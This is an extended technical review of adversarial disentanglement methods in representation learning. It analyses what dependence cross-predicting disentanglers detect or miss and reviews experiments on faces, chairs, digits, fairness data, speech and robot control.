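Some factors do inform the target, but we may not want the predictor to use them. Jaiswal and colleagues call these biasing factors. In one of their example datasets, the task is to predict whether a person has large savings, without regard to age. The 2018 method can't remove age from e1, since age helps the prediction and nothing in the objective identifies it as a factor to exclude. The 2018 paper acknowledged this limitation and warned that the method might not work where fairness was the goal.

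The extension adds a third adversary for this purpose, a discriminator D_z that guesses a labelled biasing factor z from e1. If L_z is its loss and δ the weight, the full objective becomes

min over encoder, predictor and decoder, max over Dis1, Dis2 and D_z, of α L_pred + β L_dec − γ D − δ L_z.

D_z trains on the true labels in the same phase as the disentanglers. When the encoder trains, the targets for D_z are random labels, drawn according to their frequencies in the training data. Age can move to e2, where the decoder can still use it, so removing it from e1 conflicts with neither reconstruction nor disentanglement.

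Prediction does get worse, which is why Jaiswal and colleagues describe a win-lose equilibrium. Suppose that half the people are older and half younger, and that 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger have large savings. If e1 is independent of age, any prediction made from e1 must assign large savings to the same share r of both groups. The prediction is then wrong for at least |0.8 − r| of the older group and |0.2 − r| of the younger. The average error across the two groups is therefore at least 30%, even if the original data determine everyone's savings exactly. This loss follows from the independence, so no choice of weights or network can avoid it.

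### Predicting an embedding or predicting its label

The discriminator D_z predicts a label that people have supplied, as does the lighting adversary of Xie and colleagues. The two disentanglers predict embeddings instead. Dis1, for example, predicts e2, whatever the encoder has put there, so it can react to factors that nobody has labeled and to differences within a category, such as two lamp positions that both count as "upper left".

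The disentanglers penalise overlap between the two embeddings, but not storing a factor in the wrong one. If the encoder stores the lighting only in e1, it doesn't help Dis1 predict e2, so only the reconstruction objective can move it to e2. An adversary with lighting labels would detect it in e1 whatever e2 contained.

In *DualDis*, Robert, Thome and Cord (2019) make this objection and use labels in both directions. Their network has one embedding for a person's identity and another for attributes such as glasses or a smile. One adversary is trained to predict the attributes from the identity embedding, and another to predict identity from the attribute embedding. They say that cross-predicting disentanglers only make the two embeddings "orthogonal", which does not guarantee that the attributes are removed from the identity embedding or identity from the attribute embedding. They are right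 about the attributes, but the worry about identity applies only where the predictor fails, because if e1 determines the person and e2 is independent of e1, then e2 is also independent of the person. Their solution requires a full set of attribute labels, although they also describe a version that needs labels for only a few per cent of the images.

Both approaches are still in use. *Dual-LoRA* (2026), a method for recognising speakers across languages, predicts labels. A single classifier learns to predict the language from a language embedding, and it also takes the speaker embedding as input through gradient reversal. Because the classifier has learned from the language embedding how languages differ, its reversed gradient should target those differences rather than features that merely correlate with them.

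The speech synthesiser *SelfTTS* (2026) uses two small linear networks, one to predict the emotion embedding from the speaker embedding and the other to do the reverse. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, scores the predictions, and gradient reversal trains the encoders to make them less accurate. *SelfTTS* argues against predicting labels because, if only one speaker in the data speaks expressively, the emotion and speaker labels are correlated, and an adversary that predicts speaker labels can't remove the speaker from the emotion embedding. But predicting embeddings doesn't remove the correlation. In such data, an emotion embedding that records an expressive voice also reveals who is talking, so the two embeddings can become independent only if at least one of them loses information about its own factor.

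## What dependence can the disentanglers detect, and what do they miss?

Training penalizes the encoder for dependence between e1 and e2 only through the disentanglers' squared errors. A dependence that lowers neither error therefore adds no penalty, even when the disentanglers are perfectly trained and unlimited in size.

### The best possible guess

Write E[e2 | e1] for the conditional mean of e2 given e1. For any guess g(e1) that Dis1 makes, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

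E‖e2 − g(e1)‖² = E‖e2 − E[e2 | e1]‖² + E‖E[e2 | e1] − g(e1)‖².

There is no cross term because, at any fixed e1, the differences between e2 and its conditional mean average out to zero. Dis1 can change only the second part, which vanishes when g(e1) equals E[e2 | e1]. The conditional mean is therefore the best guess, and the first part is the lowest error that any network can reach. De Plaen and colleagues rewrite this remaining error as a difference of two variances:

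lowest error of Dis1 = Var(e2) − Var(E[e2 | e1]).

For a vector, Var means the sum of the variances of its coordinates. The first term is the spread of e2, and the second measures how much the best guess of e2 varies as e1 changes.

In the 100 photographs of Ana and Ben, the lamp is on the left in 80% of Ana's pictures and 20% of Ben's. Suppose e1 gives the person, and e2 is 1 for a lamp on the left and 0 for one on the right. The variance of e2 is 0.25. The best guess of e2 from e1 is 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. These guesses have a variance of 0.09, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

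The encoder can raise this error by making the best guess of e2 vary less with e1, or by spreading out the values of e2. Spreading them out does not make the embeddings any less dependent.

### How scale can hide a dependence

Let u and v be independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the encoder outputs e1 = u and e2 = au + v, where a sets how much of u is in e2. Dis1's best guess is a × e1, which leaves an error of 1, the variance of v. Dis2's best guess is a × e2/(1 + a²), which leaves an error of 1/(1 + a²).

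| a | Lowest error of Dis1 | Lowest error of Dis2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.66 bits |

A larger a increases the predictable part of e2's variance and its total variance by the same amount, so Dis1's error stays the same. With Dis1 alone, the encoder could put any amount of u into e2 without a penalty. But Dis2's error falls as a grows, so adding Dis2 pushes the encoder to reduce a.

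Even a disentangler in each direction doesn't ensure that the embeddings are separated if the encoder can change the scale of its outputs. If it multiplies e1 by 10, Dis2's squared error grows a hundredfold. With a = 3, the lowest error Dis2 can reach is then 10, compared with 1 for independent embeddings at the original scale. Enlarging the embeddings can therefore raise the error more than separating them does, and can raise it without limit.

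Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, raise a similar objection to adversaries that predict a known attribute, such as a patient's age: shifting all the predictions increases the squared error without removing any correlation. In their setting, a retrained adversary could undo the shift, and its lowest error can't exceed the variance of age, which the encoder can't change. A disentangler predicts the encoder's own output, whose variance the encoder can change, so retraining doesn't limit the error.

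Adeli and colleagues replace the squared error with the squared correlation between the prediction and the truth, which always lies between 0 and 1. They tested this on brain scans of 122 people with HIV, who were older on average, and 223 people without. To measure how strongly the learned features depended on age, they used squared distance correlation, which is zero only for independent variables. It was 0.21 with no adversary, 0.22 with a squared-error adversary and 0.05 with the correlation adversary. The squared-error adversary lowered diagnostic accuracy from 71.6% to 64.8%, while the correlation adversary raised it to 74.2%. They suspect that the unbounded objective made the squared-error version unstable, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

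Jaiswal and colleagues restrict the embeddings to the range −1 to 1, which limits each coordinate's variance to 1 and therefore limits the error. The encoder can still raise the error by pushing values towards the two ends of the range. Normalising, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, prevents this. The lowest error per coordinate is then 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance that the best guess explains. In the example with u and v, Dis1's lowest error becomes 1/(1 + a²), the same as Dis2's.

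De Plaen and colleagues normalise over each batch of training data, so their objective no longer depends on scale. The raw embeddings can then shrink almost to zero and cause numerical trouble. To prevent this, they add a penalty that keeps the variance of each coordinate above 1.

Having two disentanglers is still useful after normalising, because one can detect dependence that the other misses. If e1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and e2 = e1², Dis1 can predict e2 exactly by squaring e1. Dis2 can recover the size of e1 but not its sign, so its best prediction is always 0, as it would be if the embeddings were independent.

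### What random targets change

The formulas so far assume that the encoder tries to raise the disentanglers' errors, but in the 2019 version of the method it trains against random targets instead. Let h be the output of Dis1, let d be its number of coordinates, and let r be the random target, with every coordinate uniform between −1 and 1. Each coordinate of r has mean 0 and mean square 1/3, so the expected loss is

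E‖r − h‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·E[r] + E‖r‖² = ‖h‖² + d/3.

The encoder can't change d/3, so it can lower the loss only by pushing the disentangler's output towards zero. If the disentangler output random noise, as Jaiswal and colleagues had in mind, the expected loss would be 2d/3, twice the loss from always outputting zero.

If Dis1 is optimal, h is the conditional mean of e2, and the average of ‖h‖² is

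Var(E[e2 | e1]) + ‖E[e2]‖².

The first term is the predictable part of e2 from the earlier formula. The total variance of e2 no longer appears, so spreading out the embeddings no longer lowers the loss, and the loss can't fall without limit. The second term does no harm once the embeddings are independent, because Dis1's prediction is then a constant that small changes to e1 don't affect.

With true targets, the encoder affects Dis2's error through both e1, the target, and e2, the input. Random targets replace e1, so the gradient reaches the encoder only through e2.

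To see why this matters, let e1 = u and e2 = au + cv, starting from a = c = 1. Dis2's best guess is then half of e2. While Dis2 is frozen, its expected error against the true target is

(1 − a/2)² + c²/4.

The encoder raises this error by lowering a and raising c, which replaces u with v. Against a random target, the expected loss is

1/3 + (a² + c²)/4,

and the encoder lowers it by shrinking a and c at the same rate. The embedding e2 gets smaller, but half of its variance still comes from u. When e2 has shrunk by half, Dis2 can double its multiplier and make the same predictions as before.

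Normalising e2 would stop the shrinking, but the loss would then be the same for every mixture of u and v, so the encoder would have no reason to change the mixture. The example shows that a disentangler's output can approach zero because its input has shrunk, rather than because the embeddings have become independent. It has only one coordinate on each side, however, and doesn't prove that random targets fail in a full network, where the prediction and reconstruction losses also act on the embeddings and the encoder can shrink some coordinates more than others.

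### Dependence that leaves the mean unchanged

With true or random targets, the disentanglers respond only to changes in the target's conditional mean. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) proves that a representation does as well as possible against the best adversary trained with squared error exactly when the target's mean given the representation is constant. This property, called mean independence, is weaker than full independence, as Schmidhuber had already warned for real-valued codes.

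De Plaen and colleagues give an example in which x1 is uniform between 1 and 2, and x2 is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation x1. x1 affects how far x2 is likely to be from 0 but not in which direction, so the best prediction of x2 from x1 is always 0. Predictability minimization would still detect this dependence, although they present it as one the method would miss. The method has a predictor for every unit, and the one that predicts x1 from x2 would find the dependence because the mean of x1 is about 1.44 when x2 is 0 and approaches 2 when x2 is far from 0.

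Both directions can fail at once. Suppose that (e1, e2) takes each of four values with equal probability:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1).

e2 could represent the position of a lamp, with −1 for left, 0 for front and 1 for right. If e1 is 1 or −1, the lamp is in front, so Dis1 should guess 0. If e1 is 0, the lamp is equally likely to be left or right, and the best guess is again 0. The same holds for Dis2 because the four points are symmetric. The lowest possible error for each disentangler is therefore 0.5, the full variance of its target, just as it would be with independent embeddings.

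Yet we can always tell from e1 whether the lamp is in front. Without e1, the entropy of the lamp's position is 1.5 bits. Once we know e1, the entropy is 0 bits half of the time and 1 bit the other half, or 0.5 bits on average. The two embeddings therefore share 1 bit of information.

The disentanglers miss this bit because e2 represents the position as a single number. An adversary that treated left, front and right as separate categories would give front a probability of 100% when e1 is 1 or −1, and left and right 50% each when e1 is 0. Adversaries that predict labels by category, such as the lighting adversary of Xie and colleagues, therefore don't miss this kind of dependence for the labels they predict.

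Embeddings made only of 1s and −1s can have the same problem if they have more than one coordinate. Let p, q and r be independent fair choices between 1 and −1, with e1 = (p, q) and e2 = (r, pqr). The product of the two coordinates is pq in both embeddings, so the embeddings share 1 bit of information. But given either embedding, each coordinate of the other is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. No squared-error predictor can detect this dependence, unlike the XOR relation that Schmidhuber's linear predictors missed.

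These examples depend on exact symmetry, which would be unlikely to occur by chance in raw data, but training can create it because the encoder is trained to make the conditional means flat. If keeping information about the lighting in both embeddings helps the encoder, it can do so in this form without a penalty.

Even an imperfect symmetry can hide most of a dependence. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) studies a variable that reveals the size of a normally distributed attribute but not its sign. If the attribute has mean 0, an adversary that tries to predict it detects no dependence. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the correlation between the best guess and the truth is still only 0.07 to 0.14, according to the paper's formula.

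Grari and colleagues train their adversary to find a function of each variable so that the two outputs are as correlated as possible. The highest correlation that any such pair of functions can reach, called the maximal correlation, is zero only when the variables are independent. In the four-point example, e2² = 1 − e1², so the maximal correlation is 1, and a disentangler that squared its target before predicting it would make no errors. De Plaen and colleagues apply the same principle, but each of their learned transformations takes only one coordinate. To detect the shared product pq, a transformation would need all of e2 as input.

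### Weak correlations that add up

Even when the conditional mean changes, the size of a disentangler's error can be a poor measure of how much information the embeddings share. Suppose e1 and e2 each have 100 normally distributed coordinates with variance 1. Each coordinate of e1 has a correlation of 0.1 with the matching coordinate of e2, and all other pairs of coordinates are independent.

The best guess for a coordinate of e2 is 0.1 times its partner in e1, which explains 0.1², or 1%, of its variance. Dis1's total error is therefore at least 99, compared with 100 for independent embeddings. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or 0.00725 bits here. The 100 pairs are independent of one another, so the two embeddings share about 0.72 bits in total.

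This is enough to tell fairly often whether an e1 and an e2 came from the same photograph. We multiply the matching coordinates and add up the 100 products. The sum averages 10 for embeddings of the same photograph and 0 for embeddings of unrelated photographs, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both cases. If we say "same photograph" whenever the sum is above 5, we are right about 69% of the time.

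Dis1 can detect these correlations. Together they would lower its error by 1, whereas a single pair of coordinates with 0.72 bits in common would lower it by 0.63. But the weak correlations are harder to learn, because in a batch of 100 photographs, two unrelated coordinates have an R² of about 1% on average by chance. An error only 1% below that of a constant guess also doesn't show that the embeddings are nearly independent.

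### A classifier for true and shuffled pairs

An alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish true pairs of embeddings from mismatched ones. Encoding a batch of photographs and shuffling the e2 vectors, while keeping the e1 vectors in order, produces the mismatched pairs. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, took this method from the statistics of independence testing and used it to make all the coordinates of a code independent. They shuffled each coordinate separately.

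To separate two embeddings, we should shuffle each e2 as a whole, since its coordinates may depend on one another. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) explains that shuffling whole blocks preserves each block's statistics and breaks only the relation between blocks. *CLEAR* (2025), which separates style from content, suggests simply shifting one of the two lists of embeddings by one place.

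Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019), in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, write the objective for two whole embeddings, which in their case describe an object's pose and its appearance. The shuffled-pair discriminator T gives each pair a score, and the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the score into a probability that the pair is true. Training maximises

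E_true[log σ(T(e1, e2))] + E_shuffled[log(1 − σ(T(e1, e2)))].

To find the best score for a given pair, let p be its probability (or density) among true pairs and q its probability among shuffled pairs. If s = σ(T), that pair contributes p log s + q log(1 − s). Setting the derivative p/s − q/(1 − s) to zero gives s = p/(p + q), and therefore

T = log(s/(1 − s)) = log(p/q).

Shuffling makes the two embeddings independent, so q is the product of their separate probabilities, p(e1)p(e2). The average of T over true pairs is then the mutual information I(e1; e2). While the discriminator learns to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, the encoder learns to lower this average.

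The discriminator does find the bit that both disentanglers miss in the four-point example. Each embedding is 0 half of the time and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, which gives these probabilities:

| Pair | Among true pairs | Among shuffled pairs | Best σ(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1/4 each | 1/8 each | 2/3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1/16 each | 0 |

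Every true pair occurs twice as often among true pairs as among shuffled ones, so T is log 2 for all of them, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms.

The best discriminator also avoids the scale problem. Multiplying e1 by 10 changes p and q by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Mutual information is symmetric, so a single discriminator covers both directions. For the 100 weak correlations, its average score would be 0.72 bits, but it would still have to learn all 100 from a limited number of photographs.

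These results hold for the best possible discriminator, and a trained one can do much worse, especially when the embeddings are long. Kim and Mnih found that training was stable with batches of 64 for codes of 10 numbers. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used a discriminator to compare data with uniform noise, which worked well up to about 8 dimensions but failed as the number grew because, with limited samples, almost none of the noise fell near the data. Shuffled pairs are an easier comparison because each embedding keeps its own distribution, but the embeddings of Peri and colleagues had 128 and 32 numbers, far more than in either test.

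Aiming for zero mutual information can also cause problems when one continuous embedding determines the other exactly. If e2 = e1², the true pairs lie on a curve, and shuffled pairs almost never land on it. The mutual information is then infinite, and the discriminator's scores can rise without limit, while the disentanglers' errors stay finite. Jaiswal and colleagues chose disentanglers over a measure of mutual information partly because disentanglers don't require random variation in the embeddings, and this example supports that reason. Their other reason was that disentanglers don't assume a particular distribution for the embeddings, but neither does a shuffled-pair discriminator.

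The two kinds of adversary are similar enough that *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021) reports successful training with both. A shuffled-pair discriminator, like a disentangler, passes gradients to the encoder, and Esser and colleagues found that their encoder learned to overpower it.

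## How well have disentanglers separated factors in experiments?

Since a high disentangler error doesn't prove independence, the best evidence comes from probes. In papers from 2018 and 2019, Jaiswal and colleagues trained the encoder without labels for the nuisance factor, then used those labels to train a two-layer probe to predict the factor from e1. The disentanglers had only one layer, so the probe was more powerful.

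### Faces, chairs and rotated digits

Jaiswal and colleagues first used the Extended Yale-B faces, training on the usual 190 photographs and testing on the roughly 2,200 others. Their second collection, Chairs, contains computer renderings of 1,393 chair models from 31 horizontal angles and two heights. The target was the chair model, and the nuisance factor was the horizontal angle, or yaw, which they grouped into front, left, right and back. They trained on every other angle and tested on the rest. For the third test, they rotated each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by −45, −22.5, 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees.

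The experiments compared three networks on each collection: an ordinary classifier with a single embedding, a network with e1, e2, the decoder and dropout but no disentanglers, and the full method. The table gives the probe's accuracy at predicting the nuisance factor, along with chance levels that assume the groups are equally common.

| Collection | Chance | Ordinary classifier | e1 without disentanglers | e1, full method | e2, full method |
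|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces (5 lighting groups) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Chairs (4 yaw groups) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Rotated digits (5 angles) | 0.20 | 0.586 | 0.409 | 0.338 | 0.77 |

The high accuracies from e2 mean that the nuisance information moved there, as intended, but some of it also stayed in e1. The 2018 paper claimed "complete removal" of lighting information from the faces, which the 2019 paper changed to "nearly complete removal". The probe's accuracy was 4 points above chance on the faces, 9 on the chairs and 14 on the digits, so even the weaker description fits only the faces.

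Accuracy at predicting the target also rose, from 0.90 with the ordinary classifier to 0.95 on the faces, and from 0.67 to 0.74 on the chairs. On digits at the five training angles it hardly changed (0.974 and 0.977), but the full method did better at unseen angles, scoring 0.856 against 0.826 at ±55 degrees and 0.696 against 0.674 at ±65. Removing a nuisance factor ought to help most at unseen angles, because a classifier that relies on the familiar ones can go wrong there.

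The full method also beat adversaries that used nuisance labels. With Xie and colleagues' labelled adversary, the probe recovered lighting with an accuracy of 0.57, yaw with 0.69 and digit rotation with 0.384. The yaw accuracy is almost the same as for the ordinary classifier, so this adversary removed almost no yaw information. An adversary trained with yaw-group labels should remove more, so I hesitate to take the comparison as evidence that working without labels is generally better.

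### What the disentanglers contribute

Most of the improvement on the faces came from the competition between prediction and reconstruction, which lowered lighting recovery from 0.60 to 0.28. Adding disentanglers lowered it only to 0.24, accounting for 11% of the total drop. On the chairs, disentanglers lowered yaw recovery from 0.54 to 0.34, or 56% of the drop, and on the digits they account for 29%. These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added, and Jaiswal and colleagues did not test disentanglers without the decoder and dropout.

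The disentanglers raised target accuracy too, from 0.94 to 0.95 on the faces, from 0.69 to 0.74 on the chairs, and from 0.972 to 0.977 on the digits.

The lighting difference of 0.04 is about three times the standard error expected from the number of test photographs. However, results can also change when a network is retrained from a different random start, and neither paper reports the size of this variation. The contribution on the chairs is large enough to be fairly convincing anyway, but the one on the faces is not.

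### Benchmarks without a nuisance probe

Three further experiments measured only target accuracy. In the first, Jaiswal and colleagues took the networks trained on rotated digits and tested them on upright digits with thinner or thicker strokes. The full method was the most accurate at all four stroke widths. Its lead was largest on the thickest strokes, where its accuracy was 0.606, compared with 0.550 without disentanglers and 0.534 for the ordinary classifier.

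Xie and colleagues' adversary, trained with rotation labels, did worse than the ordinary classifier at every width. Jaiswal and colleagues concluded that training against one labelled nuisance factor can make a network worse at handling another. Their extended comparison in 2019 weakens this conclusion. In it, a method that uses the rotation labels to penalise differences between the embedding distributions at different angles beat the ordinary classifier at three of the four widths.

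The second experiment used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. The network learned to judge whether reviews in one product category were positive and was then tested on another category, which gives 12 combinations. The full method was best on 9 of them, though five of those wins were by less than one percentage point. Its average accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 78.4% for the variational fair autoencoder, the better of its two rivals. Jaiswal and colleagues copied the rivals' scores from an earlier paper. They did not probe e1 for the product category, so it is unclear whether the gains come from removing it.

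The 2019 paper added an experiment with images from generative adversarial networks. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, Jaiswal and colleagues generated extra training pictures with unusual styles and test pictures with even more unusual styles. They did the same for Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

| Test pictures | Ordinary classifier, real data | Ordinary classifier, added pictures | Full method, added pictures |
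|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, real | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| Fashion-MNIST, unusual | 0.640 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Omniglot, real | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| Omniglot, unusual | 0.414 | 0.535 | 0.558 |

Nearly all of the improvement on unusual pictures came from the added training data. The full method gained another 1.3 points on clothes and 2.3 on characters, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from the disentanglers without a version that lacks only them.

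### What the reviewers asked for

The three NIPS reviewers of Jaiswal and colleagues' 2018 paper liked the idea but had doubts about the experiments. One asked for standard deviations and the number of runs, and wondered how the method would do on large, varied collections such as ImageNet. Another called almost all the tasks "toyish" and expected reconstruction to become harder as images grew. This reviewer also thought the baselines too weak, suggested comparing the method with a spatial transformer (a network with a built-in module for undoing rotations) on the rotated digits, and wanted a probe that predicts the target from e2.

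This last test matters because e2 can still contain the person's identity even when e1 gets a low score for lighting. The only check for identity in e2 was to train separate decoders to draw pictures from it. The faces drawn from e2 showed the lighting but no recognisable person, while the chairs still showed "limited identity information". A blurred picture is weak evidence that information is absent, since a decoder trained on squared error blurs whatever it can't predict exactly.

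The 2019 paper answered some of the requests by adding more rival methods, extending the comparison without disentanglers to the faces and chairs, and varying the weight β on reconstruction. It still did not report standard deviations, a probe for the target in e2, or a test on a large collection of natural images.

In the β experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues measured only how well e1 predicted the target. They didn't test how well it predicted lighting or rotation at each value of β, so the experiment can't confirm that accuracy initially rose because e1 lost information about nuisance factors. The rise could have another cause, such as reconstruction reducing overfitting in general.

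### Removing age and gender

Jaiswal and colleagues tested the 2019 method's extra discriminator, which predicts a labelled biasing factor, on two datasets of personal records. The Adult dataset covers 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether someone has more than $50,000 in savings without using age. The German dataset covers 1,000 people, and the task is to predict whether someone has a good credit rating without using gender.

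| Collection | Target accuracy | Probe accuracy for age or gender | Share of the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| German | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The target accuracies were the highest of the five methods compared. Xie and colleagues' adversary came close on Adult, with 0.83, but in that case the probe could predict age with an accuracy of 0.89.

Jaiswal and colleagues describe the gender result as perfect invariance because a probe that always names the larger group scores 0.67 on Adult and 0.80 on German. Accuracy can't support that claim when one group is much larger. Suppose half of the e1 vectors in German indicated a 65% chance of belonging to the larger group, and the other half a 95% chance. The best guess would always be the larger group, so accuracy would stay at 0.80, yet e1 would carry 0.11 bits about gender. A score based on the probe's predicted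 probabilities would detect that information.

These experiments also combine an adversary that predicts labels with two disentanglers, which predict embeddings. Jaiswal and colleagues did not run the experiments without the disentanglers, so the label adversary may have produced all of the separation.

### A rival's re-implementation

*DualDis* includes the missing test of e2. Robert and colleagues re-implemented the two disentanglers to compare them with their own label-predicting adversaries. They used CelebA, which has 2,000 identities and 40 attributes; the Yale faces, with lamp positions split into 14 groups instead of five; and NORB, which has 48,000 pictures of toys in five categories, taken with varying camera positions and lighting.

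The table converts their error rates into accuracies. "No adversaries" is a network with two embeddings and a decoder, trained without any disentanglers.

| Collection | Prediction | No adversaries | Two disentanglers | DualDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | Person from e2 | 76.7% | 71.9% | 1.2% |
| Yale faces | Lighting from e1 | 53.5% | 52.0% | 26.6% |
| NORB | Category from e2 | 87.8% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
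| NORB | Camera and lighting from e1 | 77.9% | 75.3% | 69.5% |
| CelebA | Person from e2 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| CelebA | Attributes from e1 | 90.6% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The Yale collection has 38 people, so chance accuracy for the first row is 2.6%. At 71.9% accuracy, the embedding meant for lighting still identified most of the people. The disentanglers changed every figure by less than five points, and Robert and colleagues call the effect weak.

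This is far worse than the original results, though several differences between the experiments could explain why. Robert and colleagues used deeper, convolutional networks, many more training photographs and finer lighting groups. They also changed the architecture slightly for the disentangler version, which they found needed shallow encoders after the layers that both embeddings share. Their result still suggests that the method doesn't transfer easily to new settings, even on the collection where it first succeeded.

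The DualDis column needs caution too, because Robert and colleagues scored their own method with the adversaries from its training, but scored the disentanglers with added classifiers that had no influence on the encoder. An encoder can learn to make its own adversary fail while keeping the information, so this comparison favours DualDis. Its 1.2% on the Yale faces is below chance, which also suggests that the encoder kept some of the information. The encoder is trained to make its adversaries give wrong answers, and consistently wrong answers still depend on the information it is supposed to remove.

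On CelebA, Robert and colleagues averaged prediction and separation into one score. DualDis scored 68.0 with all the attribute labels, 66.8 with 4% of them and 65.5 with 2%, while the best competing method in the comparison scored 65.2. They also used the separated embeddings to create training data. Starting from 240 Yale photographs, they generated 60 new pictures of each person under different lighting, which raised a classifier's accuracy from 48.9% to 58.6%.

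### Speech and speakers

Speech researchers applied the original disentanglers, which predict embeddings, to much larger and noisier collections. Hsu and colleagues used them to turn speech into text, so the speaker's voice and background noise were nuisance factors. They measured the share of characters the system got wrong.

| Collection | Without adversaries | Best adversary with nuisance labels | Two disentanglers |
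|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ0, read newspaper text | 12.95% | 12.31% | 12.24% |
| CHiME3, noisy speech | 44.61% | 42.61% | 41.86% |
| TIMIT, eight dialects | 28.76% | 28.29% | 26.86% |

The disentanglers gave the lowest error on all three, though their lead over the labelled adversary on WSJ0 is too small to be meaningful. When Hsu and colleagues trained on WSJ0 and CHiME3 together, the error on WSJ0 fell from 9.35% to 8.00%, a larger relative improvement than on either collection alone.

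Their probes showed that e1 still contained much information about the speaker. On WSJ0, a new network of the same general design as the disentanglers identified the speaker from e1 with 63.35% accuracy, compared with 67.91% for the system without adversaries and 97.92% from e2. If the probe chose among the 83 speakers in the training set, chance would be about 1%. On CHiME3, the probe identified the recording environment from e1 with 63.45% accuracy, compared with 69.24% without adversaries. So in speech, the disentanglers copied nearly all of the nuisance information into e2 without removing much of it from e1. Recognition improved anyway, so better task performance is poor evidence of separation.

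In 2019, Peri and colleagues tried the reverse task, keeping information about the speaker while removing everything else. Their input was the x-vector, a list of 512 numbers that an existing network computes from a recording to identify its speaker. They tested speaker verification, which is deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, on speech played through loudspeakers in real rooms. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

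Overall, the error rate fell from 10.30% with x-vectors to 9.07% with e1. The improvement was largest under the worst conditions, a distant microphone with other voices in the background, where the rate fell from 21.93% to 19.79%. With a nearby microphone and no added noise, e1 was slightly worse than the x-vectors (3.99% against 3.34%). In recordings of 26 meetings, e1 reduced the error rate for identifying who spoke when from 11.51% to 7.28%, although the system was given the number of speakers and the boundaries between their turns.

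To see what the embeddings contained, the researchers clustered them and compared the clusters with the true labels. Clusters of e1 matched the noise types with a score of 0.1% on a scale from 0 to 100%. The original x-vectors also scored 0.1%, so the low score isn't evidence that the disentangler removed noise information from e1. Clustering picks up only the largest differences between embeddings, which here are differences between speakers.

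In *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, Peri, Li and colleagues (2020) got very different results when they trained classifiers to predict several factors from the same kind of e1. They also tested x-vectors compressed by a standard linear method to 128 numbers, the length of e1.

| Factor | x-vector | Compressed x-vector | e1 |
|---|---|---|---|
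| Microphone | 91.0% | 83.3% | 57.4% |
| Type of noise | 94.9% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| Room | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Emotion, acted | 91.5% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Emotion, online videos | 62.4% | 61.5% | 60.4% |

The compressed version is a useful control because a shorter vector may lose information even without the adversaries. Compression explains about 8 points of the 34-point fall in microphone accuracy and hardly any of the fall in noise accuracy. But the control doesn't separate the effect of the disentanglers from the effects of the decoder and dropout, and the comparison includes no version without disentanglers.

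Even after the fall, a classifier could identify which of four types of noise was present 75% of the time, and could tell the two rooms apart almost perfectly. Room acoustics affect the whole recording, so they may be harder to separate from a voice than a particular microphone is, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The same group later added gender as a labelled factor in *To train or not to train adversarially* (Peri, Somandepalli and Narayanan, 2022). The paper compared training the network against an extra adversary that predicts gender with training the network itself to predict gender alongside the speaker. Both methods made verification errors more even between women and men, but only the adversary reduced overall accuracy. Gender helps distinguish one voice from another, so removing it makes some impostors harder to reject.

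### Robots that carry boxes

Two systems from 2026 also use adversaries to detect information in one part of a representation that belongs in the other, but these adversaries don't predict embeddings. *SplitAdapter* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a humanoid robot that lifts, carries and puts down boxes. A heavy box and a slightly weak motor can both make the robot lag behind its commands, but they need different corrections. The system therefore uses the last 50 steps of the robot's sensor readings and actions to compute two 16-number vectors, one for the load and one for the robot's own dynamics. These vectors adjust a control network whose weights stay fixed.

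One network uses the load vector to predict how the box will move, and another uses the dynamics vector to predict the robot's next state. One adversary tries to predict the box's movement from the dynamics vector, and a second tries to predict the robot's next state from the load vector. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make both adversaries' predictions worse. The encoder can't raise an adversary's error by enlarging the targets, because they are physical measurements. But the adversaries can only find information that is relevant to these two outcomes.

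Kang and colleagues tested the parts in a simulator with boxes of 2, 4 and 6 kilograms at three heights, ten times for each combination.

| Version | Completed tasks |
|---|---|
| Control network alone | 71 of 90 |
| Adapter from earlier work, with one vector | 75 of 90 |
| One vector instead of two | 81 of 90 |
| Two vectors, no gradient reversal | 84 of 90 |
| Full system | 86 of 90 |

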